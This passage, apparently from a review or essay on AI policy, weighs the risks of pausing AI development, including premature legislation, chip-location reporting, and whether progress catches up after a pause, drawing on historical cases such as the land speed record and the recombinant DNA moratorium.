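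Legislators who act early risk acting on fears that turn out to be wrong. Several of the people who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA had changed their minds by 1977, and a permanent ban in 1975 would have been a serious mistake. Barnett tries to limit this risk by recommending steps he considers cheap, such as chips that report their location. Some would still burden particular people. For example, he suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips. They would have to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead, which would favor Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

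### Whether progress catches up after a pause

Some people who worry about AI oppose a pause because they expect AI to advance suddenly when it ends. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers would have much more computing power once they could train new models again. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang. Several years of progress might then arrive in a few months, leaving society less time to adapt than if nobody had paused.

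AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for the same pattern elsewhere, checking several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, an interruption from outside, and then rapid growth back to the trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. The record then rose very fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend. American Prohibition, which Congress and the states fully reversed in 1933, also seemed a promising example, but people drank less after it than before.

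Several factors may explain why technologies rarely catch up after a ban. Investors and talented people leave the field during the ban and are slow to return. Legislators often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions. AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would probably slow progress in chips as well. By contrast, cars built to break speed records were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, which kept improving without them.

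These are good reasons to doubt that a jump is the most likely result, but the search can't rule one out. Many of the graphs had no clear trend, and few of the interruptions resembled a legal halt to a technology in huge demand. Temporary halts also end more reliably than the author implies. Cambridge lifted its moratorium on recombinant DNA after about half a year, and Congress let its ban on anti-satellite tests lapse. Germany's three-month moratorium in 2011, however, led to permanent reactor closures.

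The danger of a jump depends partly on what the pause covers. If it stopped only the largest training runs, researchers could keep improving their methods on smaller models and apply all the improvements at once when the pause ended. A pause that also covered research would leave fewer improvements to apply, but it would be much harder to write, pass and enforce.
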